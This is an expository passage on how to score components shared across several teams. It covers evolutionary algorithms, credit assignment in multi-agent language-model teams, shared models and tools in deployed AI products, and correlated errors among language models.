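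Reciprocal reward among fungi and plants works because carbon and phosphorus are scarce. A busy code runner could similarly give priority to the teams that contribute most to its upkeep. When it has spare capacity, it loses almost nothing by also serving teams that contribute nothing, so it has less reason to choose between them. An operator could still restrict access to reward contributors, but the restriction would be based on who deserves the service rather than on scarcity.

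The great tits competed because nest boxes were limited. This competition has a closer parallel in software, because an operator may have room for only so many new instances. An agent could then get more successors simply because the agents around it performed badly, just as a bird gained when its rivals arrived late.

The research on clubs and online groups applies most directly to the people who work with AI agents. If one engineer has to approve code from two teams, doubling the number of agents in both teams does not double the hours the engineer has. The teams then compete for the engineer's attention, even if they share no model, memory or tool.

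## Computing experiments in which one component serves many teams

Field researchers have to infer what a shared member does for each of its groups. Engineers who evolve software choose a rule that turns team scores into component scores, and this rule determines which components the algorithm copies. Suppose component X works in three teams, which score 10, 6 and 2, and component Y works in two teams, which score 7 each.

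| Scoring rule | X | Y | Which one the algorithm copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | 10 | 7 | X |
| Sum over teams | 18 | 14 | X |
| Average over teams | 6 | 7 | Y |
| Worst team | 2 | 7 | Y |

In most of this section, a component's successors are the exact or modified copies of it that an algorithm makes for the next round. X therefore has the higher fitness under two of these rules and Y under the other two, although the five team results are the same under all four.

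The rules differ in how they treat help for a weak team. Suppose X's third team scores 2 but would have scored 0 without X. Including that team lowers X's average from 8 to 6, which is below Y's. It raises X's sum by 2, but so would a team that scored 2 without any help from X. X's best score doesn't change in either case.

A counterfactual rule avoids both problems by comparing each team's result with what the team would have scored without the component. If X's teams would have scored 9, 4 and 0 without it, X added 1, 2 and 2, a total of 5. If Y's teams would have scored 3 and 5 without it, Y added 4 and 2, a total of 6. Y now wins by the sum too, because X's best team would have scored nearly as well without X.

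Unlike membership weights in the Price equation, these scores don't have to add up to the teams' combined output. An algorithm only needs to rank the components, so it can credit every member of a team with the team's full score.

### Neurons that take part in many networks

Engineers faced this choice in the 1990s, when they began to evolve parts of neural networks separately. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, joined by connections of different strengths. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1996) presented SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), a method that evolves a population of neurons and builds networks out of them.

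The Chessprogramming wiki's page *David E. Moriarty* lists the steps in one generation of an algorithm that evolves neurons. The algorithm picks neurons at random, builds a network from them, tests it on the task and adds the network's score to the total of every neuron in it. After testing many networks, it divides each neuron's total by the number of networks the neuron was in, then breeds new neurons based on these averages.

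An average is fairer here than in the opening example because the algorithm draws the teams at random. Over many draws, each neuron has good and bad partners in similar proportions, so a high average is some evidence that the neuron itself is useful. With only two or three networks per neuron, the average would still depend heavily on luck in partners.

In *Efficient Learning from Delayed Rewards Through Symbiotic Evolution*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen tested SANE on the inverted pendulum, a standard problem in which a controller has to keep a pole upright. SANE found effective networks 9 to 16 times faster, in processor time, than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, a reinforcement learning method. It was also twice as fast as Q-learning, another reinforcement learning method, and GENITOR, which also evolves networks. The methods differed in many ways besides how they scored shared parts, so the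 gains are evidence for SANE as a whole and not for averaging in particular.

One reason for its success is that a neuron's score depends on which other neurons are common. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, a textbook chapter, explains that a good network needs many different kinds of neurons. If one kind starts to take over, networks fill with near-duplicates and score badly, which gives other kinds an advantage. This keeps the population varied without a separate rule for diversity.

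A later version of SANE changed the scoring rule so that a neuron's score was the sum of the scores of the best five networks it took part in. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, used this version to evolve players of the board game Go on small boards. Their system had 2,000 neurons and 200 "blueprints", each of which listed the 100 neurons for one network, so the average neuron filled ten places.

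X would beat Y by 18 to 14 under this rule. The change protects a neuron that is excellent in some networks and useless in others. But it also favors neurons in many networks, which have more chances of five good results, while a new neuron in only two networks has only two scores to add up. The blueprints also evolve, so a combination that works can stay together instead of having to be drawn again by chance.

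A neuron in ten networks is like a model with ten instances, because nothing that happens in one network changes how the neuron behaves in another. SANE still has to combine the neuron's results from all ten networks, because it keeps or replaces the neuron as a whole rather than each use of it separately.

### Best, average and worst partners

SANE is an early case of cooperative coevolution, in which an algorithm evolves the parts of a solution separately and scores each part by how well the solutions that include it perform. Often each position in the solution has its own population. In ESP, a successor to SANE, one population supplies candidates for the first neuron in the network, another for the second, and so on.

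The same method can evolve teams of agents. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* describes three simulated predators that chased prey as fast as themselves across a space without edges. Each predator evolved in its own populations, and the score was how often the whole team caught the prey. Two predators evolved to drive the prey ahead of them, while the third stayed in place to block it. Evolving the predators separately worked better than evolving one network to control all three.

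An engineer can't test a candidate with every possible partner, so they must decide which partners to use and how to combine the results. Suppose controller A scores 10 with one robot body and 2 with each of four others, while controller B scores 6 with each of the five. A wins 10 to 6 if the engineer counts only each controller's best score, but B wins 6 to 3.6 on average score and 6 to 2 on worst score.

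The right answer depends on how the engineer will use the controller. If the engineer wants to build one robot, the best-partner rule finds the pair that scores 10, while the average rule may discard one member of that pair. If customers will fit the controller to whatever bodies they own, B is better. The worst-partner rule suits cases where a single failure would be very serious.

Alcaraz-Herrera, Tsompanas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Fitness Averaging Strategies in Cooperative NeuroCoEvolution for Automated Soft Actuator Design*, compared several ways of averaging fitness. They evolved the body and controller of a soft, bending device that might one day steer a catheter. They tried each candidate, from populations of 25 bodies and 25 controllers, with the best 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10 members of the other population. Each pair's score was how far the free end of the device moved.

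The researchers compared four rules over 30 runs of each arrangement. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, and the harmonic mean divides n by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The geometric and harmonic means are both low if any one score is low. The weighted mean sorts the scores and gives the highest the most weight, for example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three partners.

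For X, the weighted mean is 7.2, the arithmetic mean 6, the geometric mean 4.9 and the harmonic mean 3.9. Y's scores are all equal, so all four means are 7. X therefore ranks above Y only under the weighted mean, which is the closest of the four to the best-team rule.

The weighted mean with two partners produced the best bodies overall. The weighted mean also came first with seven and ten partners, and tied for first with the arithmetic mean with three. With five partners, the arithmetic mean was better. Alcaraz-Herrera and colleagues suggest that this irregular pattern comes from the weights they chose, which rewarded a high score less strongly with five or seven partners.

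The design favoured rules that stress high scores, because the researchers judged each rule by the single best body it found and tested candidates only with the best available partners. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to score a component that has to work with ordinary or poor teams. Using two partners also required only 50 simulations per generation, compared with 250 for ten.

### Testing a network without one of its neurons

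Rules based on team scores alone can't distinguish a useful component from one that happens to be on good teams. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* describes a remedy that Agogino, Tumer and Miikkulainen tried in 2005. They tested a network with and without a given neuron and used the difference in score, together with the network's own score, as the neuron's fitness. This method found significantly better solutions, and found them faster, on tasks such as balancing two poles and steering exploration vehicles.

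Keeping the network's own score in the calculation also helps because differences alone undervalue backups. Suppose a network scores 10 and contains two neurons, either of which can steer a robot away from a wall. Removing one leaves the score at 10, so each neuron has a difference of 0, even though removing both lowers the score to 4. An algorithm that used only differences would not favor keeping either neuron.

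Such backups are common in evolved networks. When researchers used ESP to evolve a robot that ran through a maze, most of its neuron populations performed at least two jobs to some extent, such as slowing down before an obstacle and turning away from one. Because their jobs overlapped, a flawed neuron did less damage.

These tests take more computation when teams share components, because the effect of removing a component can differ in every team. A code runner might be essential to one team and redundant in another, so testing it in only one would give little information about its total value.

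### Programs that several teams share

Genetic programming evolves computer programs by copying the better ones with random changes. *Symbiosis, Complexification and Simplicity under GP* (Heywood and Lichodzijewski, 2010) uses a version in which teams consist of references to programs in a common pool, so several teams can use the same program. Each program has one fixed answer, such as a category for a medical record, and calculates a number, called its bid, from the data. The team gives the answer of its highest-bidding program.

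Heywood and Lichodzijewski warned that selection on a program could disturb other teams that use it. Their algorithm therefore copies a program before changing it. The new team gets the changed copy, and every other team keeps the original. By contrast, when a provider retrains one model for all its customers, they all get the changed version.

The algorithm keeps 120 teams and deletes the worst 60 in each generation. It does not score programs, and it deletes a program only when no remaining team refers to it. *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents* (Kelly and Heywood, 2017) extends the method to *tangled program graphs*. This version deletes half of the complete players in each generation and copies survivors to fill the gaps, but it still removes a program only when it belongs to no team.

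The effect of the rule depends on how many teams survive. Suppose there are six teams, the five from the opening example and a sixth that scores 3 without X or Y. If the top three survive, they are X's team, which scores 10, and Y's two teams, which score 7. If each is then copied once, X is in two teams and Y is in four. But if only the top team survives, X remains and Y disappears.

A program in such a system therefore survives by the best-team rule, since one good enough team can save it. How widely it spreads depends on how many of its teams survive, which favors programs that are useful in many teams. Neither survival nor spread depends on the average across its teams, so also being in a team that fails does not harm a program.

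The rule also saves programs that contribute nothing to a winning team. Heywood and Lichodzijewski limited this by checking teams that had reached their maximum size, which was ten programs in these experiments. The algorithm removed any program that had never made the winning bid in the team being checked. The program could still survive in another team where it was useful, because the check measured its contribution to each team separately.

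Their way of scoring teams may also reduce overlap. A team gets 1 point for an example that only it classifies correctly. If two teams classify an example correctly, each gets the cube of one half, or 1/8. Teams that share most of their programs tend to get the same examples right, so they lower each other's scores.

### Teams inside other teams

In tangled program graphs, whole teams can also be shared. A program's output is at first a simple action, such as a joystick movement. A random change can replace that action with a reference to another team, which then makes the decision. Kelly and Heywood use the term "root team" for a team that no program refers to, and each root team is the starting point of one complete player.

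Only root teams receive scores, and only their copies undergo changes. Desnos, Sourbier and colleagues (2021) explain in *GEGELATI*, a paper on software for building such graphs, that the algorithm can't delete a team that others refer to unless it becomes a root team again. If two root teams use the same team and one of them is deleted, the shared team remains. If both are deleted, it becomes a root team, receives its own score and can be deleted like any other.

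This could be a harsh test for a specialist. A team that learned to handle one part of a game might be valuable to ten players but do badly when it has to play the whole game. Its fitness then changes suddenly when its last user disappears, even though the team itself has not changed.

Kelly and Heywood call the process "group-level" selection because the algorithm evaluates teams as wholes. It is close to second-kind selection, since each new team starts as a copy of one parent team. References to other teams in the population blur this line of descent, much like the ready-made parts that AI lineages can exchange.

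They tested the method on 20 Atari video games in which an earlier deep learning system had not reached human level. The graphs beat that system in 15 games and passed human level in 7 of those. Each decision used only part of a graph, so the players needed much less computation. These results show that evolution can build capable players out of shared parts, but the comparison was with a very different kind of AI, so the benefit of sharing remains unknown. The 2010 experiments have a similar limit. Their teams were more accurate and simpler than single programs, but the experiments didn't compare teams that share programs with teams that don't.

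Recent work has moved from joystick games to controlling simulated bodies. In *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) evolved 1,000 separate controllers alongside 500 graphs that could refer to them. The task was to get a two-legged running figure past five obstacles: a wall, a low tunnel, a maze, a jump and a flight of stairs. A controller trained on one obstacle almost always failed on the others.

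Vacher and colleagues compared two ways of choosing survivors. In tournament selection, the agent with the highest overall score in a small random set wins. In lexicase selection, the algorithm puts the obstacles in random order, keeps the agents that did best or nearly best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on. An agent that is far better than all others on the stairs but poor elsewhere survives whenever the stairs come first, which happens one time in five.

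Graphs with lexicase selection clearly outperformed the other three combinations of agent type and selection method, in ten runs of each. On the stairs, the best agent in the population reached 99% of the score of a specialist trained only on stairs, compared with 63% under tournament selection. The graphs could use specialists whose strengths did not show in average scores. However, lexicase selection requires the engineer to know the separate tasks in advance.

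The best graph used five controllers, one of which handled both the jump and the stairs. The graph reached 77% of the specialist's score on the stairs but only 16% on the jump, so how good the shared controller looks depends on which task is used to judge it. Vacher and colleagues also found that the best single graph did worse on individual obstacles than the best specialists in the same population, so the graphs weren't making full use of the available parts.

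### Re-running a team of language models

The same question applies to messages in teams of language models. One agent drafts a plan, another carries it out, and the team receives a single score. Training then makes an agent more likely to produce messages like those that earned credit, so a message's successors are similar messages in later runs.

The simplest rule gives every agent the team's score. MAGRPO, a common method of this type, is group-relative, meaning it compares each run's score with the average of several runs on the same task. A score of 10 where the average is 9 earns +1, while a score of 7 where the average is 4 earns +3. This corrects for differences in task difficulty, and it would help compare components or stored skills that different teams use on different work. But a useless agent still gets the same credit as the teammate that solved the problem.

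Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure each message's contribution by re-running the team. Their method, C3, goes back to a recorded point in a run, replaces one message with alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team continue to the end several times. With equal numbers of continuations, the credit for alternative j is:

credit_j = Q_j − average Q of the other alternatives

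Here Q_j is the average final score after alternative j. Suppose an agent could have written four plans, and the team solves the problem in 75%, 50%, 25% and 50% of the continuations. The first plan gets 0.75 − 0.42 = +0.33, and the third gets −0.33.

This differs from removing the agent. Without the reviewer's message, the writer has to work from a blank input that it would never normally receive, so the result measures the value of having a reviewer at all. An operator needs that figure to decide whether to keep the reviewer. C3 measures which messages lead to better results, which the operator needs to know when choosing between two versions of the reviewer.

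The re-run is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts. Random events can be drawn again instead. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee if anything relevant is missing from the record and can't be redrawn. Even with a complete record, chance adds noise, which can be reduced by running more continuations. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, the variance of the noise in one credit is a third of the variance in the final score after a given message.

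Chen and colleagues tested C3 on workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, using small open models from the Qwen3 family. In a two-agent team, one agent wrote a plan and the other wrote the solution. C3 ranked alternative plans using four continuations of each, and the researchers compared its rankings with a separate reference ranking based on 16 continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73, so C3 was close to the limit of the test. A critic, a model trained to predict the final score, had a correlation of 0.29 using the same data.

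In training, C3 scored 8.28 percentage points higher than MAGRPO on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. It used 37% fewer training tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than MAPPO, a method that relies on a critic. The noise in each credit does not depend directly on the number of agents, but when the number of re-runs is fixed, longer workflows leave fewer for each decision point. With eight re-runs per problem and five decision points, each point gets fewer than two on average, which is too few to compare.

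### Estimating credit without extra tests

Re-running a team can take a lot of time or labour if each result needs a long test or a human judge. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra evaluations for teams whose agents act in a fixed order. It first uses regression to express the team's score as a sum of contributions from each agent's action. It then uses the models to predict what later agents would do after a different action, and estimates the resulting score from the regression.

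An agent's credit has a direct part and an indirect part. Suppose a reviewer writes notes half of the time. Skipping them saves effort worth 0.10 to the team and writing them saves nothing, an average of 0.05, so the direct credit for writing is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. The writer agent's expected contribution is 0.42 with notes and 0.26 without, an average of 0.34, so the indirect credit is 0.42 − 0.34 = +0.08. The total credit for writing notes is therefore +0.03, despite the negative direct credit.

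This depends on how well a sum describes the team. If a team succeeds only when exactly one of two agents changes a file, the value of each agent's choice depends on what the other does. Deshmukh and colleagues handled a game like this by adding terms for pairs of actions. In simpler simulated tasks with 16 agents, the error in COSAC's credits was 30 times smaller than that of MA-GRPO, their name for the method that gives all agents the same score.

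They also trained teams of language models and measured regret, the gap between the reward a team gets during training and the best it could get. COSAC's regret was 17% lower than that of the best alternative without a critic on science questions that agents answered by consensus, and 61% lower than MA-GRPO's on Python programming problems. COSAC needs fewer evaluations than C3, but it depends on the regression, whereas C3 observes the actual result of each alternative.

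None of these experiments included an agent that served several teams. Both methods define credit for one team with one final score, so they would have to change to handle a case like the bug-handling agent. Its context contains messages from both billing and search, and both affect its next message, so an exact re-run would need a record of both teams' work.

The re-run would also have to continue both teams' work to the end. Suppose one of the agent's messages raises billing's success rate by 0.2 but lowers search's by 0.3, because it delays work that search needs. The message's credit is 0.2 if we count only billing's results, but −0.1 if we add the results of both teams. If the company gives billing twice the weight of search, the total is +0.1. Re-running can measure the effect on each team accurately, but the company still has to decide how to combine the effects.

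### One agent for everyone or one for each user

In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues varied whether users shared an agent. They simulated four settings in which users drew on shared resources, and groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

The result is evidence that a shared agent can be good for a group, at least when its users could otherwise interfere with one another. One plausible reason is that an agent working for everyone can consider the burden each request puts on the other users, which an agent working for one user has less reason to do. The result may not hold for teams that have plenty of hardware and no shared resource to protect.

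Better results for the group don't show that selection would favour sharing. Suppose four users each get 10 units of benefit from a shared agent. If all of them switch to their own agents, each gets 6. But if only one switches, that user gets 13 and the others get 8 each. That user gains by switching, even though the group's total drops from 40 to 37.

As with altruism in the two groups of ten, the outcome depends on the level of selection. Personal agents will spread if a provider copies whichever kind of agent serves its own users best within each group. The common agent will spread if companies copy the whole arrangement of the most successful group. Testing this would require many groups, some with a common agent and some without, and several rounds in which the groups' results determined which arrangements continued.

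## What deployed AI systems show about shared members

Engineers who run an evolutionary algorithm know exactly which components it copied, but companies that sell AI products rarely publish such precise information. Public records mostly describe usage, such as how much text an app sends to each model or how often developers install a tool. In this section, a model's successors are the new models that developers make from it, and a product's successors are the new products or agent teams that its owner starts because of its results. Public records hardly ever count a product's successors, so this section relies on usage and revenue as proxies.

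### How far products share models and tools

Developers publish and download models on the website Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million of these models and links each one to its parent wherever its developer had recorded one. The family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 members over five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct offspring, of which five were fine-tuned (trained further) and 13 were quantised (stored with less precise weights to save memory). Only two of the 18 had offspring of their own. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

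Products that run different descendants of Granite share an ancestor but not a member. Most of these models have a single parent. Merged models have two or more, so the same successor is again counted more than once. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent. If merging becomes popular, they expect that nearly all the models could end up in one connected network, which would leave no separate families to compare.

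The family trees leave out many related models because they include only the links that developers recorded. For instance, two sizes of the same company's model usually appear as the roots of separate trees.

OpenRouter passes requests from apps to hundreds of models, so its records help show how products share models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of more than 100 trillion tokens that went through the service. Researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz saw which model handled each request but not the text. In late 2024, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled over half of the traffic to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A year later, no open-weight model handled more than a quarter of it. These figures exclude companies that run such models on their own hardware.

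Codesota's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* rearranged OpenRouter's figures for 30 apps over 30 days in spring 2026 to show how many apps used each model. It counted an app as using a model if the model was among the app's 20 most used.

| Model | Apps that used it | Apps that used it most | Share of all tokens | Share of estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 27 | 4 | 8% | 3% |
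| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 3 | 7% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 4 | 4% | 0.5% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 15 | 2 | 15% | 11% |

The figure of 27 is doubtful because another table on the same page shows only 21 apps using any Qwen model. The count may have included some apps twice by treating the free and paid versions of the model separately. Even so, most of these apps clearly had several models in common.

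A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party covers the private use that OpenRouter does not capture. It examines three American companies: Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Their uses of Chinese models include customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs one customised Qwen model as an assistant for guests and hosts, and another that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on running each of 25 Chinese model families.

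The committees' chairs want American companies to stop relying on these models. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, but the chairs' report explains why it is hard to measure. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Two companies could therefore depend on the same original without knowing it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) raises a similar concern about companies that buy services from the same few providers, since none of them can see that the others share its dependency.

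Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 33,319 related repositories on GitHub. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 19,388 tool servers that offer 177,436 tools, and gives download figures for 3,854 of the servers. These numbers overstate how much agents share. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of an earlier sample of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned.

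Download counts are also a poor measure of overlapping membership. A team that downloads a tool server normally runs its own copy, which it does not share with other teams. A remotely hosted server can work for many teams at once, but nobody has to download it, so it may not appear in the figures.

### Which measures of success belong to one product

A usage record can credit a product only if each request identifies it. The programmer Willison explains in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* that a tool can attach its name and web address to its requests, and OpenRouter then credits it with the tokens. This total combines all of the tool's users. On Willison's chart for a month in 2025, one model handled 480 million tokens and the next 32 million, and Willison guessed that a single user caused the difference.

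Even when usage can be traced to a single product, different measures may rank products differently. Codesota's *Who burns the most on LLM inference* (2026) lists 39 apps by their traffic over 30 days in August 2026. Fish Audio, which generates voices, made 2.6 million requests, compared with 2.1 million from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But Codex used 123 billion tokens and Fish Audio used 35 billion. Both Codex figures are incomplete because it can also call OpenAI's models directly.

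Token counts can rise even if nobody uses a product more often. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request grew from about 1,500 tokens of input and 150 of output to about 6,000 and 400. At those lengths, the same number of requests uses nearly four times as many tokens.

Revenue can be attributed to a single product if customers pay for it separately, but not if one subscription covers several products. It is also a poor measure of the success of a model that people can download. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, told the House committees that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used.

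Other outcomes depend on all of a model's uses together. Suppose a provider keeps a model running only while it brings in at least $100,000 a month, and three customers pay $60,000, $50,000 and $10,000 to use it in their products. The model survives if the smallest customer leaves. If either of the other two leaves, the provider retires the model and the remaining customers lose it too. A counterfactual rule would therefore give each of the two larger customers full credit for the model's survival.

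| Outcome | Can one trace it to a single product? |
|---|---|
| Requests and tokens | Yes, if each request names the product |
| Revenue | Yes, if customers pay for the product separately |
| A change in the model's price | The effect on each product's costs, but usually not the reason for the change |
| Retraining of the model | The effect on each product's results, but usually not the reason for the change |
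| Retirement of the model | Which products lose it, but usually not whose use was too low |

A price rise of $1 per million tokens adds ten times as much to the cost of a product that uses ten times as many tokens. An operator comparing products can measure this effect exactly and still have no way to divide responsibility for the rise.

### When a provider withdraws a shared model

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how a flaw at a major provider or the withdrawal of a popular model could hit many businesses at once. It estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 80% of the market.

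The effect of a model's withdrawal on a product depends partly on where the model runs. Airbnb keeps its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, so if Alibaba stopped publishing new models, Airbnb's existing copies would still work and it would lose only later versions. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would have this kind of delayed effect. When a provider hosts the model itself, it can cut off every customer on the same day.

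It also depends on how hard the model is to replace. An app that already uses several models through OpenRouter can send its next request to a different one. DoorDash, by contrast, estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

Codesota's counts don't follow apps through a real withdrawal, but they make it possible to work out how exposed the apps were to one. Suppose Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Opus 4.6 that spring:

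| Position of Claude Opus 4.6 in the app | Apps |
|---|---|
| Most used model | 3 |
| Second or third most used | 10 |
| Fourth to twentieth | 11 |
| Not among the 20 most used | 6 |

The three apps in the first row would probably have had to change the most, and most of the others could have moved the work to models they already used more. This is only a rough guide to which apps would have failed, because a model that handles little of an app's traffic might still do one job that no other model can.

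If all 24 apps had moved their Opus traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the load on Sonnet from the 30 apps would have risen by 90%. The withdrawal of Opus could therefore have slowed down an app that relied on Sonnet and had never used Opus. An outage across all of Anthropic's models would have been worse because it would have removed Sonnet too. Anthropic's models appeared in 27 of the 30 apps and were the most used in six.

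Treating the apps as 30 independent cases would therefore be a mistake, and we can estimate how large a mistake. Assume that an app fails whenever its most used model fails, and that different models fail independently. If s_m is the share of apps whose most used model is m, the number of independent cases is:

effective number of cases = 1/Σ_m s_m²

Across the 30 apps, 14 different models ranked as the most used, none of them in more than four apps. By the formula, the 30 apps are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, or about 8 if all of a provider's models fail together. In the second case, a manager who averaged the 30 apps' results as if they were independent would report a margin of error about half as large as it should be. The calculation overstates dependence among apps with good backup models and understates it among apps whose different models run in the same data centre.

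### Errors that competing teams share

Several teams can also fail at once while every model is running normally. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites an argument that institutions using the same classification algorithm have perfectly correlated errors. Errors vary more between instances of a language model, because their contexts differ. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

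In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public datasets. In the first, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, called Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

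Shared origins explained only part of this. In the first set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. Accuracy also mattered. According to the regression for Helm, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on about 74% of their joint errors. A company that buys from several leading providers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

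Models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It samples each model's answer to every question five times, then compares a pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer as each other.

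For competition between teams, it matters more how often they fail at the same time. Two teams that both fail a task get the same score whether or not they made the same mistake, and the measure used by Kim and colleagues starts only after both have failed. Consider two teams that each fail 20 of 100 tasks:

| | Both fail | Only one fails | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 4 | 32 | 64 |
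| They share 15 failures | 15 | 10 | 75 |

Only the tasks in the middle column separate the teams, and shared failures reduce them from 32 to 10. In general, if each team's result has variance σ² and any two teams' results have correlation ρ, the expected variance among the teams is:

variance among teams = σ²(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is 0.69, so the variance among teams, which selection acts on, falls to 31% of what it would be with independent failures. Some of the lost variance is luck, which would not have helped selection improve the teams. A manager who tests both teams on the same tasks may even find a real difference easier to detect, because the shared failures cancel out. But the 15 tasks that both teams fail give the manager no reason to prefer either team, so competition between them does not correct the fault behind those failures.

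Some of the variation remains in the system however many teams there are. For n teams, the variance of their average result is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below σ²ρ. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, calls this persistent risk an aggregation floor. A model can do well on every standard test and still contribute to a high floor, because those tests examine one deployment at a time.

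*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes direct evidence that different AI models fail together. Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, and programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Within a team, a reviewer can likewise overlook the faults that a writer based on the same model tends to make.

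Shared errors can make team scores less accurate as well as more similar. Many companies use one model to judge the output of others. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted mistakes they had also made themselves. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. If an operator started new teams based on such scores, teams built on models related to the judge could become more common without doing better work.

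Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models to rate 60 real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%. If all firms used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuitable.

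More variety was not always better for the firms. In a version where each firm could hire one person, they did best with the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than models chosen at random, but they were more accurate. Among the arrangements that used language models, the firms did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model.

### Growth in use and selection among teams

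Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. This growth may involve no selection among teams, even though it looks like the spread of a successful type. Suppose 100 teams are running, 10 of them on a Chinese model. If 40 others switch to that model because it is cheaper, its share rises from 10% to 50%, although nobody has started, copied or closed a team. The House committees say Chinese models appeal to businesses because of their cost, ease of customisation and performance, any of which could lead a company to change the model in a team it already has.

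Growth in the number of teams doesn't by itself show that some groups are fitter than others. If a company's billing and search products both grow from 10 teams to 20, each team has had two successors on average, and selection between the products is zero. If only billing grows, because more customers need help with bills, the Price equation will show between-group selection, even though search teams might have done just as well with the same demand.

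Developers also change models deliberately. Laufer and colleagues compared the published descriptions of related models, which list features such as language, licence and task. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would normally produce the opposite pattern, so developers probably tended to make the same changes. For example, many narrowed a model's listed languages to English. A feature can therefore become common because developers keep adding it, even if models with it have no more descendants than others.

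Public usage records are too incomplete to separate these causes. OpenRouter publishes figures only for apps that agree to tracking. In November 2026 it listed 52.9 trillion tokens for the agent Hermes, compared with 41.3 trillion in Codesota's August list. The difference may not be growth, because OpenRouter did not state the period next to the new figure. Its rankings also count tokens and requests rather than users or spending. To detect selection among teams, a researcher would need a company's own record of which team it copied to make each new one, which teams it closed, and what results led to each decision.
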